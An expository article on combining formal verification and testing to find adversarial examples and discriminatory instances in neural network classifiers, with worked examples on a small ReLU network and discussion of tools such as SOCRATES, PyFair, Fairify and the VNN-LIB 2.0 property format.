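# Combining formal verification and testing to find adversarial and discriminatory behaviour in neural networks

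## Adversarial inputs, discriminatory decisions, and two ways to look for them

Testing and formal verification are two ways of checking whether a neural network behaves as its makers intend. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on example data rather than rules a programmer wrote. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) lists criminal risk assessment, hiring and income prediction for loans among the current uses of neural networks.

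A network can do well on average and still fail in particular cases. It may change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for the eye to notice, or when a loan applicant's record differs only in race, sex or age. Testing means running the network on chosen inputs to look for such cases, while formal verification means trying to prove that a whole set of inputs contains none.

### What a network computes

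In a feed-forward network, numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back. Each layer is a row of units called neurons. In the standard definition, given in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases. In a classifier, the last layer usually has one neuron per label, and the network's answer is the label with the largest value. If there are only two possible answers, the network can use a single output, whose sign determines the answer.

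A network small enough to work out by hand, adapted from Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

y = 1 − 0.1·ReLU(x1 + 6·x2) − 0.1·ReLU(x1 − 6·x2)

The input x1 can take any value from 0 to 8 and x2 any value from −1 to 1, and the decision is positive when y ≥ 0. For the input (4, 0), both hidden neurons have the value 4, so y = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the decision is positive. The calculations that follow use this network.

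### Small changes to an image

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a human viewer, but the image network GoogLeNet classified it as a gibbon. An adversarial example is an input that is close to a given input but that the network classifies differently. A common measure of closeness is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the limit on that change is written ε (epsilon).

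How can changes too small to see have such an effect? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a piece of arithmetic. Take a neuron with n inputs whose weights have an average size of m. Raise every input that has a positive weight by ε, and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. The weighted sum then grows by ε·m·n. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and ε = 0.007, it grows by 7, although no input has moved by more than 0.007. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. (This is also why a tester who merely sprinkles noise on images may find nothing.)

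Their evidence included a model with no hidden layers, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Adversarial perturbations with ε = 0.25, on pixels running from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. So linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. They also argued that it is the main cause in deep networks, but this experiment alone cannot settle that.

### Changes to a person's protected attributes

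A protected attribute is an input feature, such as race, sex or age, that should not by itself change a decision. A discriminatory instance is an input for which the network's decision changes when only the protected attributes change.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, give an example from the Census Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They found two records, each with 13 attributes, that differed only in gender but received different predictions from their network. Their search created both records by altering a real one for which the prediction was the same for both genders. It changed five other attributes, including weekly working hours and native country, before the prediction depended on gender.

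In the example network, x1 is the protected attribute. The input (4, 0) gives 0.2. Changing only x1 to 8 gives 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, which flips the decision, so (4, 0) is a discriminatory instance. Every input to this network is a discriminatory instance, because setting x1 to 0 gives at least 0.4 and setting it to 8 gives −0.6, whatever the value of x2. Ma and colleagues pair (4, 0) with (8, 1) instead, because their looser definition also lets the unprotected attributes change slightly.

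Individual fairness, in the strict sense used here, means that no discriminatory instance exists. The idea goes back to a more general definition in *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). That definition assumes a distance d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task, and a classifier M that assigns each person probabilities over outcomes. Fairness requires D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If d(x, y) is zero whenever x and y differ only in protected attributes, both people must get the same outcome probabilities, which is the strict definition again.

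Dwork and colleagues acknowledged that justifying a particular distance was among the hardest parts of their framework. Fixing a list of protected attributes avoids much of that difficulty, but *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) points out that changing someone's race while keeping their postcode may produce a combination that few real people have.

Group fairness instead requires some statistic, most simply the approval rate, to be equal across protected groups. Suppose ten people from group A and ten from group B apply for a loan, and the lender considers two rules. Rule 1 approves everyone with a high income. Rule 2 approves high earners in group A and low earners in group B.

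| Applicants | Number | Approved under rule 1 | Approved under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, high income | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Group A, low income | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, high income | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Group B, low income | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Approval rate, group A | | 60% | 60% |
| Approval rate, group B | | 40% | 60% |

Rule 1 satisfies individual fairness, because nobody's decision depends on group membership, but it fails parity. Rule 2 achieves exact parity, but all twenty applicants would get the opposite decision if they belonged to the other group.

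Dwork and colleagues describe why a firm might do something close to rule 2. It deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority so that it can later use their poor results to justify excluding the minority. Their counterpart to rule 1 is a lender that shows better loan offers to people with better credit scores. People with similar scores get similar offers, but a group with mostly low scores mostly sees the worse ones.

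The gap also occurs in trained models. *FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) matched people in one group with similar people in another and looked for pairs with different outcomes. It identified subgroups at risk of harm even in some models that met group fairness criteria. Conversely, tools that look for discriminatory instances would not flag rule 1, however large the difference in approval rates became.

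### What a test can show and what a proof can show

Testing and verification both start from a property, a statement of the form "every input (or pair of inputs) that meets a precondition produces output that meets a postcondition". A violation is a concrete input or pair that breaks the property, and falsification is the search for a violation.

Suppose a tester examines the example network at x2 = 0 and tries x1 = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The outputs are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which are all positive decisions, so the six tests find no violation. A tester who stopped there would miss the violation at x1 = 6, where the output is −0.2, a negative decision. Akash and colleagues adapt a maxim of the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra to say that testing can show that discrimination is present, but never that it is absent.

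Testing is still useful, mainly because verification can take too long. Huang and colleagues note that verification is NP-hard even for simple input-output properties, so in the worst case every known method becomes impractically slow as networks grow. Running a network on one more input takes little computation, and any violation found this way proves that the property does not hold.

A verifier searches for an input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition. It returns SAT (short for "satisfiable") if such an input exists, which means the property is false, and UNSAT if none exists, which means the property holds. It returns unknown if it reaches no conclusion, perhaps because time ran out. These names can confuse newcomers, since UNSAT is the result the user hopes for. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and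 colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly contest for these tools, which uses the same convention.

In the example network, a verifier can return "unknown" even when it has plenty of time. If x1 is restricted to the range from 0 to 3, the output never falls below 0.1, so every decision is positive, there is no discriminatory instance, and the right answer is UNSAT. Suppose a verifier saves effort by computing the largest value of each hidden neuron separately. Each can reach 9, so the verifier concludes only that y is at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8, which does not rule out a negative decision. The two neurons cannot both reach 9 at once, because one needs x2 = 1 and the other x2 = −1, but this method does not account for that, so it has to return "unknown".

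Such a verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports "no violation" when one exists, but it is not complete, meaning that it does not always reach a yes or no answer, even given enough time. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual trade-off between exact constraint solving, which is complete but struggles with large networks, and approximation, which scales better but may leave true properties unproved. Some approximate solvers return "violated" where the method above would return "unknown". *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that the property may still hold in such cases, so a "violated" result needs a concrete violation to confirm it.

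Some tools return UNSAT without guaranteeing that it is correct. One entrant in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, samples inputs and optimises from the most promising ones to estimate the range of possible outputs. If that range excludes a violation, it returns UNSAT. But the estimated range can be narrower than the true one, and its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Even a method that has been proven sound can give wrong answers if its implementation contains bugs, as *SoundnessBench* (2024) stresses.

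A correct UNSAT result covers only the stated property, input set and model. In the example network, raising the upper limit on x1 from 3 back to 8 changes the result to SAT, because the pair (4, 0) and (8, 0) violates the property. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms assume exact real-number arithmetic, while computers run networks with rounded numbers, so a case very near the boundary may come out differently in practice. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, few verification methods cover the data processing around the network, so proving a property of a bank's credit network does not by itself prove it for the bank's lending.

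### Why researchers began to treat the two failures together

In both adversarial examples and discriminatory instances, a permitted change to an input flips the label the network assigns. For an image, any pixel may change by a small amount. For a loan applicant, the protected attributes may change by any amount, but all other attributes must stay the same.

Pham, Li and Sun (2020) complained in *SOCRATES* that each existing tool handled its own kind of network and property. They argued that algorithms for robustness (the absence of adversarial examples) "can easily be extended" to individual discrimination, and their platform offered a common language for stating both properties. The same search engine found violations of both. It took about a second to alter an image of a handwritten 7 so that the network no longer labelled it as a 7, without changing any pixel by more than 0.1. It flipped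 an income prediction in less than a second by changing only the person's age.

The income result has a minor flaw because the search changed the age code from 4 to 2.8769. Ages in that dataset are whole-number codes, so the changed input corresponds to no actual record. A method that varies pixel values continuously needs some adjustment before it can handle categories.

"Easily" is also too strong for proofs. Akash and colleagues observe that robustness is typically a claim about inputs near a given input, whereas individual fairness is a claim about every pair of inputs, anywhere in the input space, that differ only in protected attributes. A verifier built for robustness is therefore not enough to certify individual fairness. This is compatible with *SOCRATES*, because its income example concerned a single given record, and extending robustness to fairness is easy around a single record.

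Another reason to check for both failures is that either check alone can miss something. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2024) gives examples from census income data, using pairs of applicants who differ only in race. The alterations changed the wording but kept the meaning, such as replacing "Female" with "Lady". In one pair, the prediction for the Black applicant stayed correct while the prediction for the other applicant became wrong, so a robustness check on the Black applicant alone would have passed. In another pair, both predictions became wrong. A check for individual fairness alone would have found no fault there, because the two applicants were still treated equally.

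## Writing robustness and fairness as one kind of property

In the common language that SOCRATES offers for robustness and fairness, every property has the form

∀x. precondition ⇒ postcondition

which reads "for all x, if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds". The x may stand for one input or several. Pham and colleagues take a black-box view of the network, so the conditions refer only to inputs and outputs, never to hidden neurons. Each condition consists of equations and inequalities joined by "and" or "or".

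In their notation, x[0] is the first number in the input x, and L(x) is the network's label for x, meaning the position of its largest output, counting from 0. Write d(x, y) for the largest difference between x and y in any single number. Four properties then look like this, where a free input is one that ranges over everything the precondition allows:

| Property | Free inputs | Precondition | Postcondition |
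|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu property 2 | x | x[0] ≥ 55947.691 and x[3] ≥ 1145 and x[4] ≤ 60 | L(x) ≠ 0 |
| Local robustness | x | d(x, x0) ≤ ε | L(x) = L(x0) |
| Global robustness | x, y | d(x, y) ≤ ε | L(x) = L(y) |
| Individual fairness | x, y | x[0] ≠ y[0] and x[1] = y[1] and … and x[n] = y[n] | L(x) = L(y) |

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks are a standard test for verifiers. Property 2 is a reachability property: inputs in a certain range must lead to outputs in a certain range. Its precondition describes another aircraft that is far away and much slower. Output 0 is the score for the advice "clear of conflict". These networks choose the advice with the lowest score, so the postcondition requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest.

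Local robustness replaces the separate limits on x[0], x[3] and x[4] with a single limit on the distance from x0, a fixed input such as a particular photograph. L(x0) is a known constant, so the postcondition still compares one label with one constant. Global robustness replaces x0 with the variable y. Individual fairness keeps the postcondition of global robustness but replaces the distance limit in the precondition with the requirement that x and y differ in the protected attribute, here x[0], and are equal in every other attribute.

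Fixing one of the two people makes fairness a property with one free input again. Pham and colleagues did this in their income example. Their precondition sets the ten unprotected attributes to the values in a given record and adds "x[0] ≠ 4 or x[7] ≠ 0 or x[8] ≠ 1", so at least one of age, race and gender must differ from that record. The postcondition is L(x) = 1, where 1 is the record's label.

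The "or" in that precondition matters. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use "and" in the corresponding place, so every protected attribute has to differ. Suppose a network approves white men and Black women but rejects white women and Black men. Any two of these applicants who differ in both race and sex get the same decision, so the "and" version finds no fault. (Their experiments checked one protected attribute at a time, where the two versions agree.)

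### One run or two

Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that local robustness needs only one free input because the fixed input, x0, serves as a reference point. Once the label of x0 is known, running the network once on x shows whether x is a violation. Global robustness and fairness have no such reference point. The example network's output of 0.2 for (4, 0) is neither right nor wrong by itself, and is part of a violation only when compared with the output of −0.6 for (8, 0).

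Computer scientists call a property that compares several runs of a program a hyperproperty. The standard way to check one is self-composition, which combines copies of the program into a single larger program. A pair of inputs that violates the original property becomes one longer input to the combined program, so an ordinary verifier can search for it. Athavale and colleagues apply self-composition to a neural network by duplicating every variable and constraint that describes it.

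Duplicating the network makes a query much harder to solve. A constraint solver may have to consider two cases for each ReLU neuron, one where it outputs zero and one where it passes its input through. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) points out that n neurons can therefore split a query into 2^n branches, and that a fairness query needs two copies of the network and twice as many input variables. The worst case is then 2^(2n) branches, so a network with 50 hidden neurons goes from about 10^15 branches to about 10^30. Solvers can rule out many branches without exploring them, but they start from a much larger problem.

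Global robustness also has a problem in its definition, which more computing power can't fix. Boetius and Leue note that the literal definition requires a network to give every input the same label. This is because small steps connect any input to any other, and no step may change the label. In the example network, (5, 0) gives exactly 0, a positive decision, while (5.001, 0) gives −0.0002, a negative one. However small ε is, some pair of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary will be closer together than ε.

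There are several ways to repair the definition. One is to limit how much the output scores may change, instead of requiring identical labels. Another gives the network an extra label for inputs where it is not robust and exempts those inputs. Athavale and colleagues add a condition on confidence, which is the highest probability the network assigns to any label. Their property is

closeness(x, y) and confidence(x) > κ ⇒ L(x) = L(y)

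where κ (kappa) is a threshold the user chooses. The same formula covers robustness and fairness, and only the closeness condition changes between them. The drawback is that a proof no longer covers pairs in which the network is unsure about both inputs. For a lender, those are likely to be the applicants near the cut-off.

Strict individual fairness needs no such repair, because the unprotected attributes stay fixed and so no chain of small steps can form. Any network that ignores the protected attributes satisfies it and can still give different people different labels. But Boetius and Leue consider this kind of fairness too simplistic a standard for real decisions, since a developer can satisfy it just by withholding the protected attributes from the network.

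### The dual network

Plain self-composition gives each copy of the network a complete input. For strict fairness, this needlessly duplicates the unprotected attributes, which are the same in both inputs. PyFair, the tool presented in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025), avoids this by building a dual network, in which two copies of the original share the unprotected attributes. The dual network's input is (p, n, p′), where p and p′ are the two people's protected attributes and n is the unprotected attributes they share.

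The construction starts by splitting the first weight matrix into W_P, the columns that multiply protected attributes, and W_N, the columns that multiply the rest. The first weight matrix of the dual network is then:

| | p | n | p′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | W_P | W_N | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | W_N | W_P |

The zeros keep each person's protected attributes out of the other person's copy. From the second layer on, the copies have nothing in common, so each weight matrix W becomes a block-diagonal matrix, with W in two opposite corners and zeros elsewhere:

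| | First copy's neurons | Second copy's neurons |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | W | 0 |
| Second copy | 0 | W |

Each copy has the same biases and activation functions as the original network. A final node compares the labels the two copies assign and outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

In the example network, x1 is protected and x2 is not. The original first layer computes x1 + 6·x2 and x1 − 6·x2, so W_P is the column (1, 1) and W_N is the column (6, −6). The dual has three inputs and four hidden neurons, with these weights:

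| Hidden neuron | x1 | x2 | x1′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy, neuron 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| First copy, neuron 2 | 1 | −6 | 0 |
| Second copy, neuron 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Second copy, neuron 2 | 0 | −6 | 1 |

The next layer computes y = 1 − 0.1·h1 − 0.1·h2 and y′ = 1 − 0.1·h3 − 0.1·h4, where h1 to h4 are the values of the hidden neurons in the order of the table. For the input (4, 0, 8), the hidden values are 4, 4, 8 and 8, so y = 0.2 and y′ = −0.6. The decisions differ, so the comparison node outputs 1. For (4, 0, 2), the outputs are 0.2 and 0.6, so the comparison node outputs 0.

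PyFair relies on the theorem that the original network has a discriminatory instance if and only if the dual network outputs 1 for some input in D2. Here D2 is the set of all (p, n, p′) for which p differs from p′ and both (p, n) and (p′, n) are in D, the set of valid inputs to the original network.

The proof follows from the definitions in both directions. If the original network has a discriminatory instance, there are two valid inputs (p, n) and (p′, n) with p ≠ p′ and different labels. Then (p, n, p′) is in D2, and the comparison node outputs 1. Conversely, if the dual network outputs 1 for some (p, n, p′) in D2, then (p, n) and (p′, n) are both valid, differ only in protected attributes and get different labels. The theorem is simple, but it allows a tool designed for single inputs to search for pairs.

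Many networks with two possible answers end in a sigmoid, a function that uses an exponential to turn the final number into a probability. Solvers handle exponentials badly, but the sigmoid crosses 0.5 exactly where its input crosses 0, so a tool can leave it out and have the comparison node compare the signs of the final numbers. PyFair and Fairify both do this. Fairify's formula requires one output to be strictly above 0 and the other strictly below it, so it misses cases where an output is exactly 0. In the example network with x2 = 0 and x1 between 5 and 8, the formula has no solution, although (5, 0) gets a positive decision and (8, 0) a negative one. Trained networks rarely output exactly 0, so the gap is small.

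The earlier tool *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) gives each copy of the network its own complete input, so even the first weight matrix is block-diagonal. For census records with 13 attributes, 3 of them protected, it needs 26 inputs and PyFair needs 16. The separate inputs let CertiFair set a tolerance δ[i] for each attribute and treat two people as similar if |x[i] − y[i]| ≤ δ[i] for every i. PyFair's copies share the same unprotected attributes n, so its dual network cannot represent two people who differ slightly in those attributes.

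### Looser and narrower versions of fairness

Biswas and Rajan define two variants of individual fairness for their verifier, Fairify. The first is ε-fairness, which replaces x[i] = y[i] with |x[i] − y[i]| ≤ ε[i] for each unprotected attribute. For example, two people might count as similar if their ages differ by up to five years. The two people must still differ in a protected attribute, and a violation is still a pair with different decisions.

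ε-fairness, which Biswas and Rajan call a relaxed query, is a stronger requirement than strict fairness because relaxing the precondition brings more pairs under the property. A difference of zero is always within the tolerance, so a network that satisfies ε-fairness also satisfies strict fairness. The reverse does not hold. A network that ignores sex and approves everyone aged 25 or over, and no one younger, is strictly fair with respect to sex. With an age tolerance of one year, however, it violates ε-fairness because it treats a man of 24 and a woman of 25 differently, even though only their ages affect the decisions.

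The requirement is even stronger than this suggests, because ε-fairness checked over the whole input space bans the use of any attribute whose tolerance allows a single step. Suppose that sex is protected and the tolerance for age is at least one year. A man of 30 must get the same decision as a woman of 30 with the same other attributes, and she must get the same decision as a man of 31. Repeating the argument for 31, 32 and so on shows that age cannot affect anyone's decision. A lender that legitimately considers income would have to set the tolerance for income to zero, or exempt low-confidence decisions as Athavale and colleagues do.

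Tolerances also make little sense for categories. If a dataset codes occupations as numbers, occupation 3 is no more similar to occupation 4 than to occupation 9. Athavale and colleagues define the distance between two categories as 0 if they are the same and 1 otherwise, and set the tolerance to 0.5, so that only identical categories count as close.

The second variant, targeted fairness, checks only a group defined by lower and upper limits on each attribute. In Biswas and Rajan's example, a developer wants to know whether a network treats loan applicants fairly if they have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales. This is a weaker requirement than fairness for everyone because it covers fewer pairs. The example network is fair for the target group with x1 between 0 and 3, but not over the full range of x1.

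### Which inputs count as valid

All of these properties depend on the set D of valid inputs, which the user has to spell out. A solver knows nothing about people and will return any numbers that satisfy the formula. Huang and colleagues list the constraints that PyFair needs:

- Continuous attributes need lower and upper bounds.
- Integer attributes and categories need a finite list of permitted values.
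- Categories in one-hot form, where each category has its own 0-or-1 input, need a constraint that exactly one of those inputs is 1.

Without the last constraint, a solver could return an applicant who is both married and divorced, or 0.4 married and 0.4 divorced. A missing integer constraint causes the same kind of error in the SOCRATES example, where the age code is 2.8769.

Normalisation, the rescaling of attributes before they reach the network, can also cause mistakes. Suppose a developer rescales ages from 18 to 68 to the range 0 to 1. One year becomes 0.02, so a tolerance of five years has to become 0.1. If the developer forgets to rescale the rule that ages are whole numbers, the verifier considers only 0 and 1, meaning ages 18 and 68, and could return UNSAT without checking any age in between.

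If D is too large, the solver may report violations that involve impossible people, but an UNSAT result still holds for all real people. If D is too small, every reported violation involves valid inputs, but an UNSAT result may miss violations among the people left out. Bounds taken from data can make D too small. Biswas and Rajan take theirs from the training data, which gives a range of 1 to 100 for weekly working hours in the census dataset, so their proofs do not cover anyone outside the ranges in that data.

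### File formats

Developers can compare tools only if the tools accept the same problems. SOCRATES describes each task in one file, written in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The "model" field holds the network's layers, weights and input bounds, the "assert" field holds the property, and the "solver" field names the analysis method. Users can write the property as a full formula or fill in a template. The local robustness template takes the original input, the distance function and the largest permitted distance. The fairness template takes a list of integers that identifies the protected attributes.

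By 2020, Pham and colleagues had collected 12,347 tasks in this format, each pairing a network with a property. They took tasks from earlier publications, trained some more networks, and reported that they had not yet found a task the format could not express. But about 10,000 of the tasks concern the local robustness of one image network on handwritten digits, while the fairness tasks use just three networks and check them at sample records.

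The yearly verification competition uses two other formats: ONNX, an exchange format for trained networks, and VNN-LIB, a language for properties. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The VNN-LIB file describes a violation rather than the desired behaviour. For an image of a 7, it contains the permitted range of each pixel and the condition that some other digit scores at least as high as 7.

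Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could describe only one network with one input and one output. That was enough for local robustness, but it left no direct way to state global robustness or fairness. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that people worked around this by merging copies of the network into a single ONNX file. The verifier could then no longer reuse results from one copy when checking the other, and the file it checked was no longer the one in use.

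Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on December 14, 2025. It allows several networks in one query, and so it can state properties over two runs or two networks. The statement "equal-to" declares that two networks are the same file, which covers fairness and global robustness. Another statement, "isomorphic-to", declares that two networks have the same structure but possibly different weights, for example before and after retraining. After a line giving the version, a fairness query for the example network could look like this:

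```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [1]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 8.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 8.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -1.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.0))
(assert (< V[0] 0.0))
```

The first two blocks declare two runs of the same network, with inputs X and U and outputs Y and V. The next three lines set the bounds, and the line after them makes the unprotected attribute equal in both inputs. The last two lines require a positive decision in the first run and a negative one in the second. X = (4, 0) and U = (8, 0) satisfy every line, so the correct answer is SAT. The query does not need to state that X[0] and U[0] differ, because identical inputs could not produce different outputs.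 To check ε-fairness instead, the user would replace the equality with two inequalities that limit the difference between X[1] and U[1], and would also have to state that X[0] and U[0] differ.

The "float32" in each declaration is also new, since version 1.0 had no way to specify whether numbers were exact or rounded. Roy and colleagues expect "equal-to" to make verification much faster, because a solver can reuse the bounds it derives for one copy on the other.

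Adoption was quick. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file, and the organisers aim to switch to that version completely in 2027. The tools handled most of these files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not recognise. The standard allows for such gaps. Daggitt explains that it defines subsets of the language that different verifiers may support, so a tool that accepts version 2.0 files may still be unable to process a query about two runs.

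## Searching for violations by sampling and optimisation

Once a property is written down, the simplest way to look for a violation is to draw inputs at random and check each one. This can take a long time. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, report between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10^15 possible inputs for the tabular datasets they used. Optimisation directs the search by measuring how far an input is from being a violation, then changing the input to reduce that distance.

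### Turning a property into a loss

SOCRATES does this for any property in its language. A violation meets the precondition and breaks the postcondition, so Pham and colleagues translate the formula "precondition and not postcondition" into a loss, a number that is never negative and that should shrink as the input gets closer to a violation. Here A and B are conditions, v and w are the two numbers in a comparison, and k is a small positive constant such as 10^-9:

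| Condition | Loss |
|---|---|
| A and B | loss(A) + loss(B) |
| A or B | loss(A) × loss(B) |
| v > w | max(0, w − v + k) |
| v ≥ w | max(0, w − v) |
| v < w | max(0, v − w + k) |
| v ≤ w | max(0, v − w) |
| v = w | the absolute value of v − w |
| v ≠ w | 0 if they differ, otherwise k |

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, which matches "and". A product is zero if any factor is zero, which matches "or".

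The constant k separates strict comparisons from non-strict ones. Without it, an output of exactly 0 would have zero loss for the condition y < 0, although 0 is not below 0. With it, the loss at that point is k. A loss of zero therefore guarantees a violation. (The reverse is true except for hair's-breadth cases: an output that is below 0 by less than k still has a tiny positive loss.)

Take the example network at (4, 0), where y = 0.2 and the decision is positive. Keep x2 at 0 and let x1 vary from 0 to 8. A violation needs x1 ≠ 4 and y < 0, so the loss is max(0, y + k), plus an extra k while x1 is still 4. With x2 = 0, both hidden neurons equal x1 and the output is y = 1 − 0.2·x1. Its gradient in x1 is −0.2, meaning that y falls by 0.2 for each unit added to x1. Gradient descent moves x1 in the direction that lowers the loss, by the size of the gradient times a chosen step size. With a step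 size of 2, each step adds 0.4:

| Step | x1 | y | Loss, ignoring k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 5.2 | −0.04 | 0 |

The decision flips once x1 passes 5, and the search stops with the violating pair (4, 0) and (5.2, 0). By default, SOCRATES uses an optimiser called L-BFGS-B, which also estimates how the slope is changing and keeps every input within its permitted range.

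The calculation works because it compares a score with 0. If it compared labels, the gradient would be zero everywhere and would give the optimiser no direction in which to move. Under the rule for "≠", the condition L(x) ≠ 1 has a loss of k for every input with label 1, however close that input is to the boundary. A useful loss must therefore express the condition in terms of scores, for example "the score for label 0 is greater than the score for label 1".

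### Gradient attacks on images

Attacks on image networks work the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image in a single step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction increased the network's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind. After each one, it moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. In the example network, PGD from (4, 0) with ε = 0.5 raises x1 to its limit of 4.5, where y = 0.1.

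The 2017 attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which Pham and colleagues cite among their inspirations, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, rather than using a fixed ε. It does this by minimising the size of the change and a penalty on the scores together. The penalty has the same "max" form as the SOCRATES loss and stops falling once the wrong label is ahead by a chosen margin.

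PGD is still the usual baseline. Since 2020, many researchers have used AutoAttack for published comparisons of image classifiers. It runs four attacks in sequence, including two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and one attack that uses no gradients. The gradient-free attack matters because some defences make gradients useless without making the network more robust.

### What SOCRATES found in 2020

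Pham and colleagues ran their optimiser on 2,494 tasks. They allowed changes of up to 0.1 per input number in the robustness tasks, and used only samples that the network classified correctly. Their text gives 992 violations, but the rows of their results table add up to 1,002:

| Tasks | Number | Violations found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, reachability | 171 | 28 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits), robustness | 1,378 | 472 |
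| CIFAR (small colour photographs), robustness | 283 | 281 |
| Recurrent text models, robustness | 377 | 144 |
| Bank marketing, fairness | 99 | 9 |
| Census income, fairness | 86 | 24 |
| Credit, fairness | 100 | 44 |
| Total | 2,494 | 1,002 |

The whole run took 1 hour and 49 minutes, of which the 285 fairness tasks took 11 seconds.

The CIFAR result is less severe than it looks, because a change of 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel, far more than was needed in the panda example. Three of the seven CIFAR networks also classified only 9 to 16 of 100 sampled images correctly, when guessing among ten labels would get about 10. The other four networks did much better on ordinary images, but the optimiser still found violations in 240 of their 242 tasks.

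The results that make up the MNIST total vary widely between networks. For one network with sigmoid neurons, the optimiser found violations in 91 of 95 tasks. For two networks of the same shape trained with PGD adversarial examples, it found them in 10 of 100 and 13 of 97. Such training can make a network more robust, but it can also make the loss harder to search, and these counts alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

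In the other 1,492 tasks, the optimiser stopped without finding a violation. This is weak evidence of safety, because random sampling in the same study found violations in at least 25 fairness tasks where the optimiser had not.

### The age code of 2.8769

In the census counterexample, the search changed an age value from 4 to 2.8769. The given record has the label 1, but with the new value the network's scores were 0.5486 for label 0 and 0.4418 for label 1.

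All 13 values in the given record are whole numbers. The dataset describes adults, so the age of 4 must be a code for an age band. *Dissecting Global Search* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same dataset, describes its attributes as categories, and changes them only in whole steps.

Although the altered record describes nobody, the network may still discriminate against the person in the given record, because the label might also flip at a valid age code. Rounding the search result can miss such a flip. In the example network, if x1 had to be a whole number, the result of 5.2 would round to 5, where the output is exactly 0 and the decision is still positive. The nearest whole-number violation is at 6.

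Adding the whole-number rule to the loss does not work well either. The SOCRATES language can express the rule as "x1 = 0 or x1 = 1 or … or x1 = 8", and the loss for this condition is the product of the distances from x1 to the nine values. The product is zero at x1 = 4 and rises on either side with a slope of 4·3·2·1·1·2·3·4 = 576, while the loss for the decision falls with a slope of only 0.2. Gradient descent would never leave 4 because it is a local optimum, meaning that every small move makes the loss worse, although a better point exists further away.

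A much simpler way to check a single record is to run the network on every combination of protected values, leaving the other attributes unchanged. Akash and colleagues count 90 such combinations in a census benchmark. Running all of them determines, without any optimisation, whether the protected values affect the network's decision for that record. The other fairness violations in the SOCRATES run would need the same check, because the optimiser treats every attribute as continuous.

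### From random sampling to gradients in fairness testing

The hard part of fairness testing is finding values of the unprotected attributes for which changing a protected attribute changes the decision. The tool THEMIS draws whole records at random, changes their protected attributes and measures how often the decision changes. This works well when discrimination is common. If 1% of inputs are discriminatory instances, 100 random draws have a 63% chance of including at least one, and 500 draws have a 99% chance. If only one input in a million is discriminatory, 500 draws have about a 1 in 2,000 chance.

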